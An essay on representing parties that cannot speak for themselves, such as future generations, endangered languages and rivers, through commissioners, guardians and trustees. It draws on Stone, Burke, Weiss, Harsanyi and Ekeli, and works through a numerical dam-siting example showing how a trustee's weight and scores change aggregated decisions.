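# Designated representatives for future generations, cultures and nature

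## What it means to appoint someone to speak for the unborn, a culture or a river

Some governments and courts appoint a person or an office to speak for a party that cannot speak for itself. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, the Whanganui River in New Zealand has guardians who act in its name, and other bodies look after a minority language. All of these are proxies, a general term for anyone, or any AI system, that speaks in a decision for a party that cannot take part.

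A road project shows why people might want representatives for future generations, cultures and nature. Suppose a county plans to link two towns, and the short route crosses a wetland. Engineers price the embankment, economists value the time drivers will save, landowners object or sell, and a fishing club writes letters. The planners add all this up, and the short route wins by a modest margin. But nobody spoke for the wetland, or for the people who will live in the county in a hundred years and inherit the embankment, along with any floods the wetland would have held back. Nor did anyone speak for the language of a small community that has cut reeds there for generations. The language has only a few hundred speakers left, and much of its vocabulary is tied to the place.

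In 1967, challengers to the route of an interstate highway argued in a federal court in New York that it would harm wildlife sanctuaries and pollute a lake. The law professor Christopher Stone's *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972) uses the case to illustrate standing, which is the right to be counted in a decision or, in law, to bring a case. The judge granted standing to the town of Bedford and to a residents' association called the Road Review League, but the lake had none.

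### What the sum leaves out

The planners in the example used an aggregation scheme, a rule that turns the interests or preferences of many parties into one ranking of options. Examples include majority voting and cost-benefit analysis, which puts a money value on each gain and loss and compares the totals. Every such scheme gives each party a weight, which is how much that party's score counts relative to one person's. If the scheme leaves out a party, such as a wetland, that party's weight is zero even if the planners care about it.

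Stone gives the example of a factory that does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream, where the downstream owners who sue can prove losses of only $3,000. If stopping the pollution would cost more than $3,000, the factory can pay them and keep polluting. In another version, a hundred owners lose $100 each, and none thinks it worth suing.

Some of the losses missed this way are ordinary human ones, too scattered for anyone to claim. For a polluted lake, Stone's examples are the losses of summer-home owners and the man who sells bait. A more careful count would include these. But Stone also wanted courts to hear about the death of eagles and inedible crabs, or the disappearance of a wilderness, and it is much less clear whose losses those are.

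The survival of a language and the integrity of a river are candidates for a holistic good, meaning a good of a whole that is not simply the sum of benefits to individuals. The language is the easier example. Suppose all its remaining speakers are also fluent in the national language. A family that raises its children in the national language loses a little and gains a little, and perhaps gains on balance. The total across families can stay positive every year until the last speaker dies. The sum never includes the loss of the language itself, because no single person suffered a loss of that size. The integrity of a river, meaning its flow, fish runs and floodplain working together, can be lost in the same way. Ten weirs may each do more good than harm when assessed separately, but together leave a channel that no salmon can climb.

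A sceptic will reply that this count of the losses leaves people out. Once it includes the grandchildren who would have liked to speak the language and the strangers who are glad the river exists, no loss remains beyond the losses to individuals. The lawyer Davis Keeler made this argument against Stone in an article also called *Should Trees Have Standing?* He argued that when a forest is destroyed, the only harm is to the individuals who enjoyed it as a forest, and that Stone's guardian would really be serving them. No example can refute this view, because a determined sceptic can always find another individual who bears the loss.

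It does limited damage to the practical case, though, because many of the individuals who would bear the loss are not yet alive, and a scheme that counts only the living misses them on Keeler's view too. Edith Brown Weiss, an international lawyer at Georgetown University, made the related point in *Our Rights and Obligations to Future Generations for the Environment* (1990) that cultural rights belong to a community, and a community extends over time. Someone has to raise the survival of a language, whether it is an interest beyond those of its past and future speakers or shorthand for the interests of a very large number of them. How much weight it should get depends on which it is.

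### Trustee and delegate

Someone can speak for others either as a delegate, who carries out their expressed wishes, or as a trustee, who judges what is good for them instead of following their instructions.

Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the difference between a trustee and a delegate in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774, just after the city's voters had elected him to the House of Commons. Bristol's other new member had spoken in favour of binding instructions from constituents. Burke granted that voters' wishes should carry great weight with him, but he would not take orders. "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment," he told them. He argued that making law is a matter of reason, not will, and that instructions fix the answer before the debate has begun. He added that the people who issue them may be three hundred miles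 from anyone who hears the arguments. The labels "trustee" and "delegate" came later, although Burke did call his judgment and conscience a trust from Providence.

Edmund Burke lost his seat in Bristol after going against the city's wishes on several issues. According to an editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he saw that he could not win there in 1780 and withdrew to a safe seat that his patron controlled. The editor thinks Burke was probably right on the issues, but it matters more here that Bristol could get rid of him. The unborn cannot vote out their commissioner, and neither can a river, so whoever sets up such a post has to find some other check.

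Burke's model also fits badly because a commissioner for future generations speaks for one party, while Burke said a member for Bristol should look to the good of the whole nation. Parliament, he said, was not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests. The commissioner forms a view by judgment, as Burke did, but then argues for it much as one of those ambassadors would and leaves others to weigh it against other interests. Commissioners also usually have a written mandate, which Burke lacked, stating what they must protect and by what standard.

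### Three kinds of silence

Future people will have interests but cannot yet voice them. Danielle Zwarthoed observes in *Political Representation of Future Generations* (2018) that representation looks like the straightforward way to secure those interests until one asks how to represent people who do not exist. Some of their needs are easy to guess, such as clean water and land that does not flood, but their tastes are harder. Weiss concluded in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (2008) that since nobody can predict future people's values, the living should leave them enough variety and quality to satisfy whatever values they turn out to have. That is a reason not to fill in a wetland for the road if nobody could restore it, but it offers little help in deciding whether a great-grandchild would rather have the marsh or a quicker drive to hospital.

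A stranger difficulty, made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that large decisions change who gets born. The road alters where people live and whom they meet, so in a century the county will hold different individuals from those it would have held without the road. Provided their lives are worth living, none of them can complain that the road made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. A trustee for particular future individuals would therefore have no grievance of this kind to bring. One way around this is to represent a class, whoever its members turn out to be. Weiss took this approach in *A Reply to Barresi's "Beyond Fairness to Future Generations"* (1997), arguing that future generations should hold rights as a class and that individual rights begin when a generation is alive to hold them.

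A culture is different because it has living members, and they disagree. Among the reed-cutters, a grandmother may want the village school to teach in the old language, while her daughter wants the children to get jobs in the city. A cousin who moved away thirty years ago may feel as strongly as either, and the village may doubt that he still counts. A delegate is possible here, since the members can vote. But a vote records the wishes of present members, and if most of them would give up the language, a trustee for the language has to argue against the people who speak it. That is awkward for a member and worse for an outsider. Still, a trustee for a culture has less excuse for not consulting those it represents than a trustee for the unborn or a river, because a culture's members can answer.

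A river may have no point of view. Stone did not think this mattered much. He wrote that a lawn communicates its need for water through dry blades and yellow patches, and that a guardian can say a stand of pines wants the smog stopped with more confidence than company directors can say "the corporation" wants to pay a dividend. The comparison is a good one, since courts accept such claims about companies every day. But yellow grass shows only what a lawn needs to remain a lawn, not that becoming something else would be worse from the lawn's point of view. A drained wetland, for example, may become a meadow with its own birds.

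Stone conceded in his footnotes that it is easier to say that the pines want clean air than that the mountain or the planet cares whether the pines stand. He also saw that somebody must decide the object's boundaries, because a guardian for a stream might lose a case that a guardian for the whole river system then brings again. Whoever writes a mandate for a river must therefore specify which river it covers and in what condition.

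Trustees can go wrong in different ways depending on whom or what they represent. Future generations may discover that their trustee misjudged them, while speakers of a language can object as soon as theirs does. A river's guardian can be wrong about the ecology or the terms of the mandate, but there may be nothing else to get wrong.

### From Stone's guardians to Weiss's planetary trust

Stone first asked whether trees should have standing in a property class at the University of Southern California, mostly to keep his students awake, according to Sadie Morris in *Does Nature Have Rights?*. In print, he seriously proposed legal rights for forests, oceans and rivers. He noted that these rights would not forbid cutting down a tree, just as human rights did not forbid executions in 1972.

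Stone's argument rests on legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have this status even though they cannot speak. Lawyers speak for them, as they do for infants and universities, and when an old person can no longer manage their affairs, a court appoints a guardian. Stone wanted nature to have guardians too, meaning people or bodies appointed by law to act in the name of a natural entity. An environmental group that thought a river was in danger would apply to a court to become its guardian. If appointed, the group could inspect the river, monitor what flows into it, speak at hearings on water standards and sue.

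He set three conditions for calling the river a holder of rights. It must be able to start a case, the court must take injury to it into account, and the remedy must benefit it. Under the common law of the time, a polluted stream met none of these conditions, because a landowner sued, the court weighed the landowner's loss, and the landowner kept the money.

The second condition raises the problem of weight again. Stone imagined a seaside nuclear plant that would save a million homes a dollar a year each but whose warm water would kill off a rare sea urchin. Preventing the harm would use up the whole million dollars. To value the urchins, he suggested using the cost of restoring the damage where that was feasible, or of establishing a new colony elsewhere. Beyond that, he acknowledged that a court would be making a value judgment, as it does when it prices pain and suffering, and he advised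 it to err on the high side. A critic can ask whose values the court would be applying. Stone also worried that no human beneficiary would have a selfish reason to keep watch on a river's guardian, so he suggested that the attorney general supervise it, as with charitable trusts.

Weiss applied the idea of a trust to future people in her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations*. She described each generation as both a trustee of the planet for later generations and a beneficiary of what earlier ones left. To define the terms of this trust, she imagined a generation that does not know when it will live, an idea she borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. Such a generation would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation did. Three duties follow: to conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, to conserve the quality of the environment,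 and to give everyone fair access to the inheritance. Because the first duty includes cultural resources, the trust can cover languages as well as forests.

The trustee in Weiss's theory is a whole generation rather than an official. According to Paul Barresi's summary of the book in *Beyond Fairness to Future Generations* (1997), Weiss relied for enforcement on states as guarantors and on Planetary Rights Commissions that would hear complaints. Barresi objected that group rights fit poorly with Western legal traditions, and preferred to build on individual rights. Weiss replied that the theory has to appeal beyond the West, and cited a 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court of the Philippines let 42 children sue over logging on behalf of themselves and future generations.

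International law has adopted little of what she argued for. Jane Anstee-Wedderburn, in *Giving a Voice to Future Generations* (2014), found no binding treaty that gives future generations enforceable rights. Campaigners had called for an official representative since the 1992 Earth Summit, but governments at the 2012 follow-up conference declined to create a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations.

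Individual countries acted sooner, and by 2008 Hungary and Israel had each created a future-generations office, a public body charged with protecting the interests of people not yet born. That year *Models for Protecting the Environment for Future Generations*, by the Science and Environmental Health Network and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, described the two main designs. An ombudsman reviews laws and government acts generally and makes recommendations, while a guardian argues for the best interests of the party it represents in a particular case or negotiation.

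### What the evidence has to settle

The first of two questions about any such trustee is whether it brings the missing good into the decision at all. Officials might move the road, or they might file the commissioner's letter and ignore it.

The other test is whether the appointment brings in anything besides the trustee's own taste. Suppose one guardian of the wetland cares most about wading birds and another about eels, and both would have the same facts, mandate and powers. If the route of the road depends on which of them holds the post, that is imposition, which means the outcome changes because of the trustee's own values, with everything else held fixed. A trustee could pass either test and fail the other. An office that nobody listens to imposes nothing, and a guardian with a veto may save the wetland for entirely personal reasons.

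## How a trustee changes the result when interests are added up

Both tests can be tried out on an invented valley, where a hundred people must choose between a big dam (D), a smaller dam (M) and leaving the river undammed (R). Seventy live in the town and want the electricity. The other thirty live along the river banks. Each person scores every option from 0 to 10, and the planners choose the option with the highest total.

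| | Big dam (D) | Smaller dam (M) | Undammed river (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 70 townspeople | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Each of 30 riverside residents | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 820 | 710 | 490 |

The big dam wins by 110 points, and the river has no score of its own.

Now the valley appoints a trustee with a written mandate to protect the river. The trustee scores the big dam (D) 0, the smaller dam (M) 6 and the undammed river (R) 10. The planners multiply these scores by the trustee's weight, w, and add them in, so the totals become 820 for D, 710 + 6w for M and 490 + 10w for R. D wins until 6w exceeds 110, when w is about 18. M then wins until 4w exceeds 220, at w = 55, and R wins above that.

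Counting the trustee as one more person (w = 1) gives totals of 820, 716 and 500, so the result doesn't change. One extra vote can change a decision only when the people are almost evenly split. Here the trustee would have to count as much as 19 people for even the smaller dam to win.

### One river, two trustees

Suppose a different trustee is appointed. Both candidates accept the same study, which predicts that the smaller dam would halve the salmon run. The moderate trustee thinks a river with half its salmon is still a living river, and scores M at 6. The strict trustee thinks a dammed river has lost most of what made it worth protecting, and scores M at 1. They give the other two options the same scores.

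At w = 40, the moderate trustee brings the totals to 820 for the larger dam, 950 for the smaller dam and 890 for no dam, so the valley builds the smaller dam. With the strict trustee, the smaller dam's total is 750 and the others are unchanged, so the valley builds nothing. This is imposition because the river, the facts, the mandate and the weight are the same in both cases, and only the trustee differs.

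Changing the weight w removes the trustee's influence on the result only at the extremes. Below about 18 neither trustee can change the result, and above 55 R wins with either one. With the strict trustee, D wins until w reaches 33 and R wins after that, so M never wins. At w = 20 the river fares worse under the strict trustee than under the moderate one, because the valley builds the big dam instead of the smaller one.

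The strict trustee might also be a moderate one who is exaggerating. At w = 40, a trustee who thinks the smaller dam deserves a 6 can report any score below 4.5 and get the undammed river, which that trustee prefers. Voters can also gain by misreporting. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, cites work by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showing that, under common conditions, no voting rule removes this incentive. But a voter who exaggerates is misstating their own view, and friends or pollsters may notice, whereas nobody can check a trustee's score by asking the river. A more detailed mandate would help, for instance one specifying how to score a halved salmon run, but whoever wrote it would then be making the value judgments. The next section discusses whether anyone has the right to make them.

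### Other ways to give the trustee a part

A weighted score is only one way in. The valley could instead make the trustee a party to a negotiation. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargains of this kind, which is to choose the option with the largest product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here u₁ is the first party's score for the option, d₁ is that party's score if the talks fail, and so on for all n parties. Suppose failure is worth 0 to everyone. Without a trustee, the big dam has the largest product of the three options, 10⁷⁰ × 4³⁰, or about 10⁸⁸. The moderate trustee scores the big dam 0, so including that trustee reduces the dam's product to 0. The smaller dam (M) then wins with 8⁷⁰ × 5³⁰ × 6, or about 10⁸⁵, far ahead of the undammed river at about 10⁶⁸. The trustee is only one of 101 parties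 and did not change the result when scores were added, but can rule out the big dam when they are multiplied.

The strict trustee gets the same result, since scoring M at 1 instead of 6 only slightly reduces its lead. The length of the trustee's scale does not matter either, because marking out of 100 multiplies every product by the same amount. But the result depends on the trustee scoring the big dam at exactly zero. If the score were 0.001, barely better than no agreement, D would win again. The valley also has to decide what counts as no agreement. If it means that the river stays as it is, both dams leave the riverside residents worse off than no deal, and they would refuse to sign with or without a trustee.

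With a veto, which is blunter than a weight, the trustee strikes out every option it scores below 5. The moderate trustee strikes out the big dam, and M beats R by 710 to 490. The strict trustee strikes out both dams, which leaves R, the option with the lowest total. The valley no longer has to choose a weight, but the result now depends entirely on the trustee's taste and on whoever set the threshold at 5.

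The effect of a power to delay depends on how much each year of waiting lowers a dam's score. Say each year takes half a point off every townsperson's score for the delayed dam, or 35 points in total. If the moderate trustee delays only the big dam, its total is still 715 after three years, ahead of the smaller dam's 710, but falls to 680 after four. If the planners compare these totals, the threat of a four-year delay is therefore enough to get the smaller dam. If the strict trustee delays both dams for four years, their totals fall equally, the big dam stays 110 points ahead, and the valley builds it four years late. It would take ten years of delay to bring the big dam's total below that of the undammed river.

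The valley might give the trustee no power and only require officials to consider the trustee's report. Each official then chooses how much weight to give the trustee, so the result depends on the officials' taste and may no longer depend much on the trustee's. An official who privately gives the trustee a weight of 10 builds the big dam, and one who gives a weight of 30 builds the smaller one, but both can truthfully say they considered the report. A court can check that they read it but would struggle to check how much it influenced them.

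Finally, the trustee can try to persuade people to change their own scores. If 37 of the townspeople lower their scores for the big dam from 10 to 7, its total drops to 709 and the smaller dam wins by one point. I would not call this route neutral, even though the trustee has no weight here and every score in the sum is a resident's.

Baum lists changing people's values among the ways to manipulate a collective choice. His definition is broad enough to include teaching ethics, and he thinks some changes in values are good and others bad. Flood maps the townspeople had never seen would have much the same effect whoever presented them, while the effect of a moving speech about salmon depends on the speaker.

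### Why add scores at all?

So far the planners have added scores without giving a reason. The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles consistently, in the sense that numbers can represent how good each outcome is for that person, and the better gamble is always the one with the higher average number, weighted by probability. He assumed that the ranking of what is better for the group is consistent in the same way. He also assumed a unanimity condition, usually called the Pareto principle, under which a gamble that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone is better overall. He proved that the group's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individual numbers.

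*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a version of the proof that needs almost no mathematics. Ann and Bob can each receive either a treat or their worst outcome. In one coin toss, heads gives both of them the treat and tails gives it to neither. In another, heads gives it to Ann alone and tails to Bob alone. Each of them has an even chance of the treat in either toss, so by the unanimity condition the tosses are equally good. Half the value of treating both must therefore equal half the value of treating Ann plus half the value of treating Bob, which means that the value of treating both is the sum of the values of treating each alone.

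Someone who cares about equality may object to this, because one toss always leaves Ann and Bob equal and the other never does. For that sort of reason, several philosophers accept unanimity when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles. If they are right, the argument for adding up interests fails. That would do little to help the river, though, because the argument never included it.

The unanimity condition makes the group's good depend only on individuals, as Harsanyi intended. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote him ruling out "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". A holistic good is close to what he excluded, so his theorem supports adding a river trustee to the sum only if the river is treated as an individual.

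If a trustee's scores are to be added to everyone else's, they must have the same meaning. A townsperson who gives 4 to the undammed river, 8 to the smaller dam and 10 to the big dam would be as happy with the smaller dam for certain as with a two-thirds chance of the big dam and a one-third chance of no dam. The moderate trustee's 6 for the smaller dam must likewise mean that it is as good for the river as a 60 per cent chance of no dam and a 40 per cent chance of the big one. For the strict trustee, the smaller dam is only as good as a 10 per cent chance of no dam and a 90 per cent chance of the big one. An ecologist can estimate the odds that salmon survive each dam, but not which gamble should be taken on the river's behalf.

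### When everyone prefers the option that loses

Suppose the riverside residents score the smaller dam at 3 instead of 5, perhaps because it would flood their fields and bring them little electricity. All hundred people now prefer the big dam, the townspeople by 10 to 8 and the riverside residents by 4 to 3. The smaller dam's total falls to 650.

With the moderate trustee at w = 35, the smaller dam wins with 860 points, against 840 for the undammed river and 820 for the big dam. The smaller dam wins at any weight between about 28 and 40, even though every resident prefers the big dam to it.

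A lower weight would avoid the clash in this case but not in general. If all hundred residents score two designs for the same dam equally and the trustee scores one of them a point higher, that design leads by 35 points at w = 35. If the other design then came with a rebate worth a tenth of a point to each resident, all of them would prefer it, but that design would gain only 10 points and still lose. Even at w = 1, the same would happen with a rebate worth less than a hundredth of a point to each resident.

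Kaplow and Shavell proved a general theorem of this kind in 2001 and restated it in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2004). If a method of ranking options depends on anything besides individuals' utilities, and small changes in the amount of some good do not change its rankings abruptly, then in some situation it will favour an option that everyone likes less. The theorem does not show how common such situations are. In the original version of the valley example, the trustee overrides a majority but never the whole population, because the riverside residents prefer the smaller dam to the big one.

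A defender of the trustee can answer that the river is also a party and does better under the smaller dam, so there was no unanimity to override. This is a good answer for future generations, because a trustee who speaks for 35 people not yet born is reporting the interests of individuals who belong in the sum, but for a river or a language it assumes the disputed claim that they have interests to count. A more candid defender would accept that the trustee can override a unanimous preference. Anyone who thinks the survival of a language matters beyond what it does for people must also think it worth some small loss to all of them, since otherwise its survival could only break ties.

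Kaplow and Shavell's critics, Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang, accepted the theorem for a single society with one set of preferences. But they pointed out that, without further assumptions, it does not stop different societies from using different rules for reasons unrelated to welfare. Kaplow and Shavell agreed but thought this was irrelevant because the principles they were attacking apply within a society. This gap may still be useful to a trustee. The valley could decide, because it has a river, to count its riverside residents more heavily than another valley would. If each of them counts for more than about 4.7 townspeople, the result is to leave the river undammed. No such weighting can select the smaller dam when everyone prefers the big one. The river's protection therefore depends entirely on how much its neighbours want to protect it.

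Another repair is to remove any option that everyone ranks below some other option before adding the trustee's scores. In the altered example, this removes the smaller dam. At w = 35, the undammed river then beats the big dam by 840 to 820. The rule is meant to protect the townspeople from the trustee, but it leaves them with an option they scored at 4 instead of the smaller dam, which they scored at 8.

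### Choosing the weight and the scale

All these results depend on the weight w, and the scheme has no rule for setting it. One difficulty is that only the product of the weight and the trustee's scores affects the total. A trustee who marks out of 100, giving 0, 60 and 100, has the same effect at a weight of 4 as the moderate trustee had at 40.

The residents' scales are not much better grounded. The townspeople used only the range from 4 to 10, and the riverside residents only 4 to 7. Planners who wanted everyone to have equal influence might stretch each person's scores so that the favourite option gets 10 and the least favourite 0. Applied to the original scores, this gives totals of 700, 567 and 300. A trustee with a weight of 60 would have stopped both dams before the rescaling, but now the smaller dam is chosen, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

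Harsanyi's theorem shows that some set of weights exists but doesn't specify them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, one can remove the weights from the formula by building them into the scales. To get equal weights for people, they add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Harsanyi had another argument, in which an observer chooses as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's tastes.

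Both ideas are hard to extend to a river. Impartiality requires someone to say which condition of the river matches which level of a townsperson's well-being. The observer has to imagine being a river, with a river's tastes, and it isn't clear that there is anything to imagine. If the observer tries anyway and assumes an equal chance of being any of the 101 parties, the river gets a weight of 1 and the valley builds the big dam.

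The usual ways of measuring well-being do not help much either. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe methods such as counting the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can notice, trading years of life in one condition against years in another, and measuring hormone levels, but a river has no pleasures or hormones. Another method they list, comparing changes instead of outcomes, might work for a river. A trustee could ask whether replacing the big dam with the smaller one helps the river more than removing the smaller one would. The answer would help settle whether M deserves a 6 or a 1, but not how much a point for the river is worth relative to a point for a person.

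Future people can be counted, which seems to make their trustee's job easier, but the result still depends on how heavily their interests are discounted. Suppose a hundred people will live in the valley a century from now, and all of them would score the options as the moderate trustee does. At full weight, w is 100 and the river stays undammed. Economists often discount later benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 1 per cent, a hundred people a century away weigh about as much as 37 people today, and the smaller dam wins. At 3 per cent, they weigh about as much as 5, and the big dam wins. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) cites a review of 41 studies of how people actually discount the future, which found rates from minus 6 per cent to infinity.

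Refusing to discount future interests causes the opposite problem. Once w passes 100, the trustee can override the valley's living residents even if they all give one option a 10 and the other a 0. Counting ten future generations of a hundred people each would bring w to 1,000, and the scores of the living would hardly matter.

Baum's paper is about designing AI systems to follow the combined values of society, but he notes that any scheme for combining values involves the same three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what each party values) and aggregation (how to combine the answers). *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), for example, represents the will of humanity as a table with one row for each living person. This decides standing, excluding rivers and unborn children, but the paper leaves open which rule should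 combine the rows.

Baum observes that researchers cannot survey, watch or scan people who do not exist yet, and that a rock has no brain and hardly any behaviour to measure. The only remaining method is to have someone available describe the views the absent party would hold. The valley's two trustees both did this, and one gave a 6 and the other a 1.

Giving each party one vote makes little sense if bacteria have standing. If simpler beings get a smaller vote because humans are more sophisticated, the same logic would shrink the human vote if anything more sophisticated came along. The result also depends on how finely the world is divided into parties. With one river trustee, given a weight of 10, the big dam stays ahead. If the valley appoints separate trustees for the river, its fish and its wetlands, each with a weight of 10 and the moderate trustee's scores, the smaller dam wins by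 890 to 820.

Letting the valley's residents vote on these choices would not avoid the problem. Baum argues that using a process to set its own starting terms is circular, and gives the example of women's suffrage, which men voted to introduce in many countries. If the hundred residents vote on the trustee's weight and can foresee the consequences, the seventy townspeople will choose one below 18.

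Perhaps there is no right weight to give the trustee's score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single scale can misrepresent values that people do not know how to trade off, and suggests models that leave some options unranked. The planners could report two figures for each option, the people's total and the trustee's score: 820 and 0 for the big dam, 710 and 6 for the smaller one, and 490 and 10 for the undammed river. No option beats another on both figures. This presents the choice honestly, but someone still has to make it, and whoever does will in effect be choosing a weight.

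In practice, a weight can be set by bargaining. Baum mentions the United States Senate, where every state has two seats regardless of population because small states secured that protection in 1787. The valley could negotiate its river trustee's weight, w, in a similar way, ideally before anyone knows what the next proposal will be, so that the townspeople cannot choose w to get their dam. Trustees could still differ in their scores, with one giving the smaller dam a 6 and another giving it a 1.

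## By what right a trustee speaks, and whose values it brings

Voters elect members of parliament and can vote them out, so a member who votes for an unpopular dam can cite that mandate to critics. The valley's river trustee has no such mandate, whether it scores the smaller dam at 6 or at 1.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) called the two halves of the member's answer authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is how a representative gains the position. Accountability is the power of the represented to punish a representative who goes against their wishes. Neither guarantees good work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, they determine only whether someone holds the post properly and can lose it.

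The unborn and rivers can provide neither. A language's living speakers could provide both, but only on their own behalf.

Thomas Hobbes offered a partial solution in *Leviathan* (1651). When a thing cannot authorise its own representative, he wrote, someone else can, as the owner of a bridge may appoint an overseer to maintain it. Parliaments do much the same when they appoint a commissioner for future generations. But the commissioner is supposed to correct the short-sightedness of the same parliament that appoints them.

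Accountability can also mean explaining what one did and why, which the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes from facing sanctions. She adds that when a representative already wants what the represented want, choosing the right person achieves more than policing them afterwards. A trustee for the unborn can publish reasons, and somebody can choose the trustee with care. But whoever chooses must already have some idea of what the unborn would want, which is what they hoped to learn from the trustee.

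### Knowledge and care

In *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world*, the philosopher John O'Neill (2001) asked what can justify speaking for others when there is no authorisation or accountability and the represented cannot be present. His answer was knowledge coupled with care. On this view, an ecologist who has studied a river's salmon for thirty years, and cares whether they survive, has a better claim to speak for the river than a passer-by. O'Neill did not think this settled the matter, and he called for a clearer account of how others may contest what such speakers say.

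People who claimed to speak for others because they knew and cared about them have a poor record. In teaching notes for Lancaster University in 2005, O'Neill recalled that husbands once claimed to represent their wives, and masters their servants. Burke called this virtual representation, and thought it legitimate where the speaker shared the interests and feelings of those spoken for. But he held that Irish Catholics lacked even this, because nobody in Parliament shared their interests. O'Neill thought future people and non-human nature were in a similar position.

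The notes also give a reply that draws on the political theorist Robert Goodin. Husbands wronged their wives by speaking for them because the wives could have spoken for themselves. A parent who speaks for an infant does not wrong it in this way, nor does someone who speaks for a forest, because infants and forests cannot speak for themselves. Goodin hoped that public argument would lead citizens to take nature's interests to heart, since people arguing in public have to offer reasons beyond private advantage.

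That removes the insult but not the uncertainty about what to say. An animal-rights campaigner and a conservation biologist may both know a great deal and care, yet the campaigner speaks for individual deer while the biologist may want to shoot some of them to save a rare plant. O'Neill also gives two cases in which spokespeople for nature had too much power. In India, the Karnataka Forest Department moved to remove 6,000 tribal people from Nagarhole National Park because, it said, they competed with tigers for game. Counting tigers cannot settle whether people belong in the forest. In Spain, a man living beside a protected area in the Sierra Nevada pointed to a wall he had built from local stone and said that this was nature, whereas the park was artificial.

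Knowledge would be enough if the interests of a river were simply facts that a wise person could discover. On Pitkin's reading, Burke thought of interests in roughly this way, as objective and not attached to anyone in particular. This view suits a holistic good well, because it allows a river or a language to have an interest that no individual has. But it gives an outsider no way to tell which of two well-informed trustees has discovered the interest and which has mistaken a preference for it.

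### Finding a substitute electorate

The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that a proxy electorate vote on behalf of people not yet born. Under his plan, as described in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (Kristian Skagen Ekeli, 2016), parliament would reserve some seats for representatives of future generations, and only members of environmental organisations could stand or vote in the elections for those seats. These members care about posterity and know about the environment, so they would vote out a representative who neglected it.

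The plan gives environmentalists two votes and everyone else one. Dobson suggested that they might give up their ordinary vote, which would remove this inequality. A more serious problem is that the plan decides who speaks for future generations before anyone has debated the question. Ekeli points out that other people also care about future generations, that pensions and public debt affect those generations too, and that environmentalists have no privileged knowledge of what is best for them. The representatives would be accountable to an electorate, but they would bring the values of one movement. They also could not stop a determined majority with perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the seats (Ekeli's figures, since Dobson gave none).

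Ekeli's first design, described in *Constitutional Experiments* (Ekeli 2009), gives every citizen a second vote for a reserved share of about 5 per cent of the seats, which parties founded to protect future people would contest. This avoids favouring a lobby, but voters who neglect the future in their first vote may also neglect it in their second. Ekeli calls this perhaps the plan's most important problem.

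He later dropped the special representatives and proposed that any third of the ordinary legislators could delay a bill until after the next election, or force a referendum on it one to two years later, if they believed it would seriously harm posterity. They would have to make an initial case, and opponents would then have to prove them wrong. A constitutional court could strike down a delay that it found unconvincing or cynical.

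Ekeli accepts that future people neither authorise these legislators nor hold them to account, but living voters do both. The minority can only slow the majority down, so its values never decide the final result alone. He thinks voters would punish legislators who openly abused the power, and that even hypocritical legislators would have to give public reasons.

Ekeli's example of an honest disagreement is a bill to expand nuclear power. The majority supports it for the sake of the climate, the minority opposes it because of the risk to later generations, and both claim to speak for posterity. Ekeli sees no great harm in delaying the bill, since the delay gives everyone time to argue. But the rule helps the bill's opponents more than its supporters. Legislators who think that posterity needs the reactors cannot use it to hurry the bill along, so it protects future people against harmful laws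 but not against the failure to pass good ones.

The political scientist Tine Stein proposes a similar body, an ecological council that could delay legislation. Parliament would elect its members for a single nine-year term, so they would not need to please anyone to be re-elected. Ekeli objects that the parties would fill the council with their own supporters, and would try harder to do so the more power it had.

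### Claims and audiences

People can come to speak for others without being elected. For example, many people take seriously the young climate activists who say they speak for future generations. The political theorist Michael Saward explains cases like this by treating representation as a claim to stand for a group, which audiences accept, reject or argue with.

This is a good description of how unelected spokespeople gain influence, but it is incomplete as a standard of legitimacy because everyone in the audience is alive. In *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, the political scientist Maija Setälä (2024) observes that members of a living group can object when someone misdescribes their interests, however imperfectly the public listens, but future people cannot. Politicians have therefore been free to invoke future people to argue for a habitable environment, which almost everyone accepts,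 but also for preserving certain cultural values, which is open to dispute, or restoring an empire.

Setälä distinguishes misrepresenting future people, which means getting their interests wrong, from neglecting them, which means giving those interests too little attention. Appointing a trustee mainly addresses neglect. It may make misrepresentation worse, because an official with a title and a staff can spread a mistaken view of future people's interests further than a backbencher could.

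Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (2022), try to repair Saward's account by asking whom future people would accept as their representative if they could be asked. They compare this with a relative who consents to treatment for an unconscious patient. The relative must consider what the patient would have agreed to and may not simply follow their own preferences.

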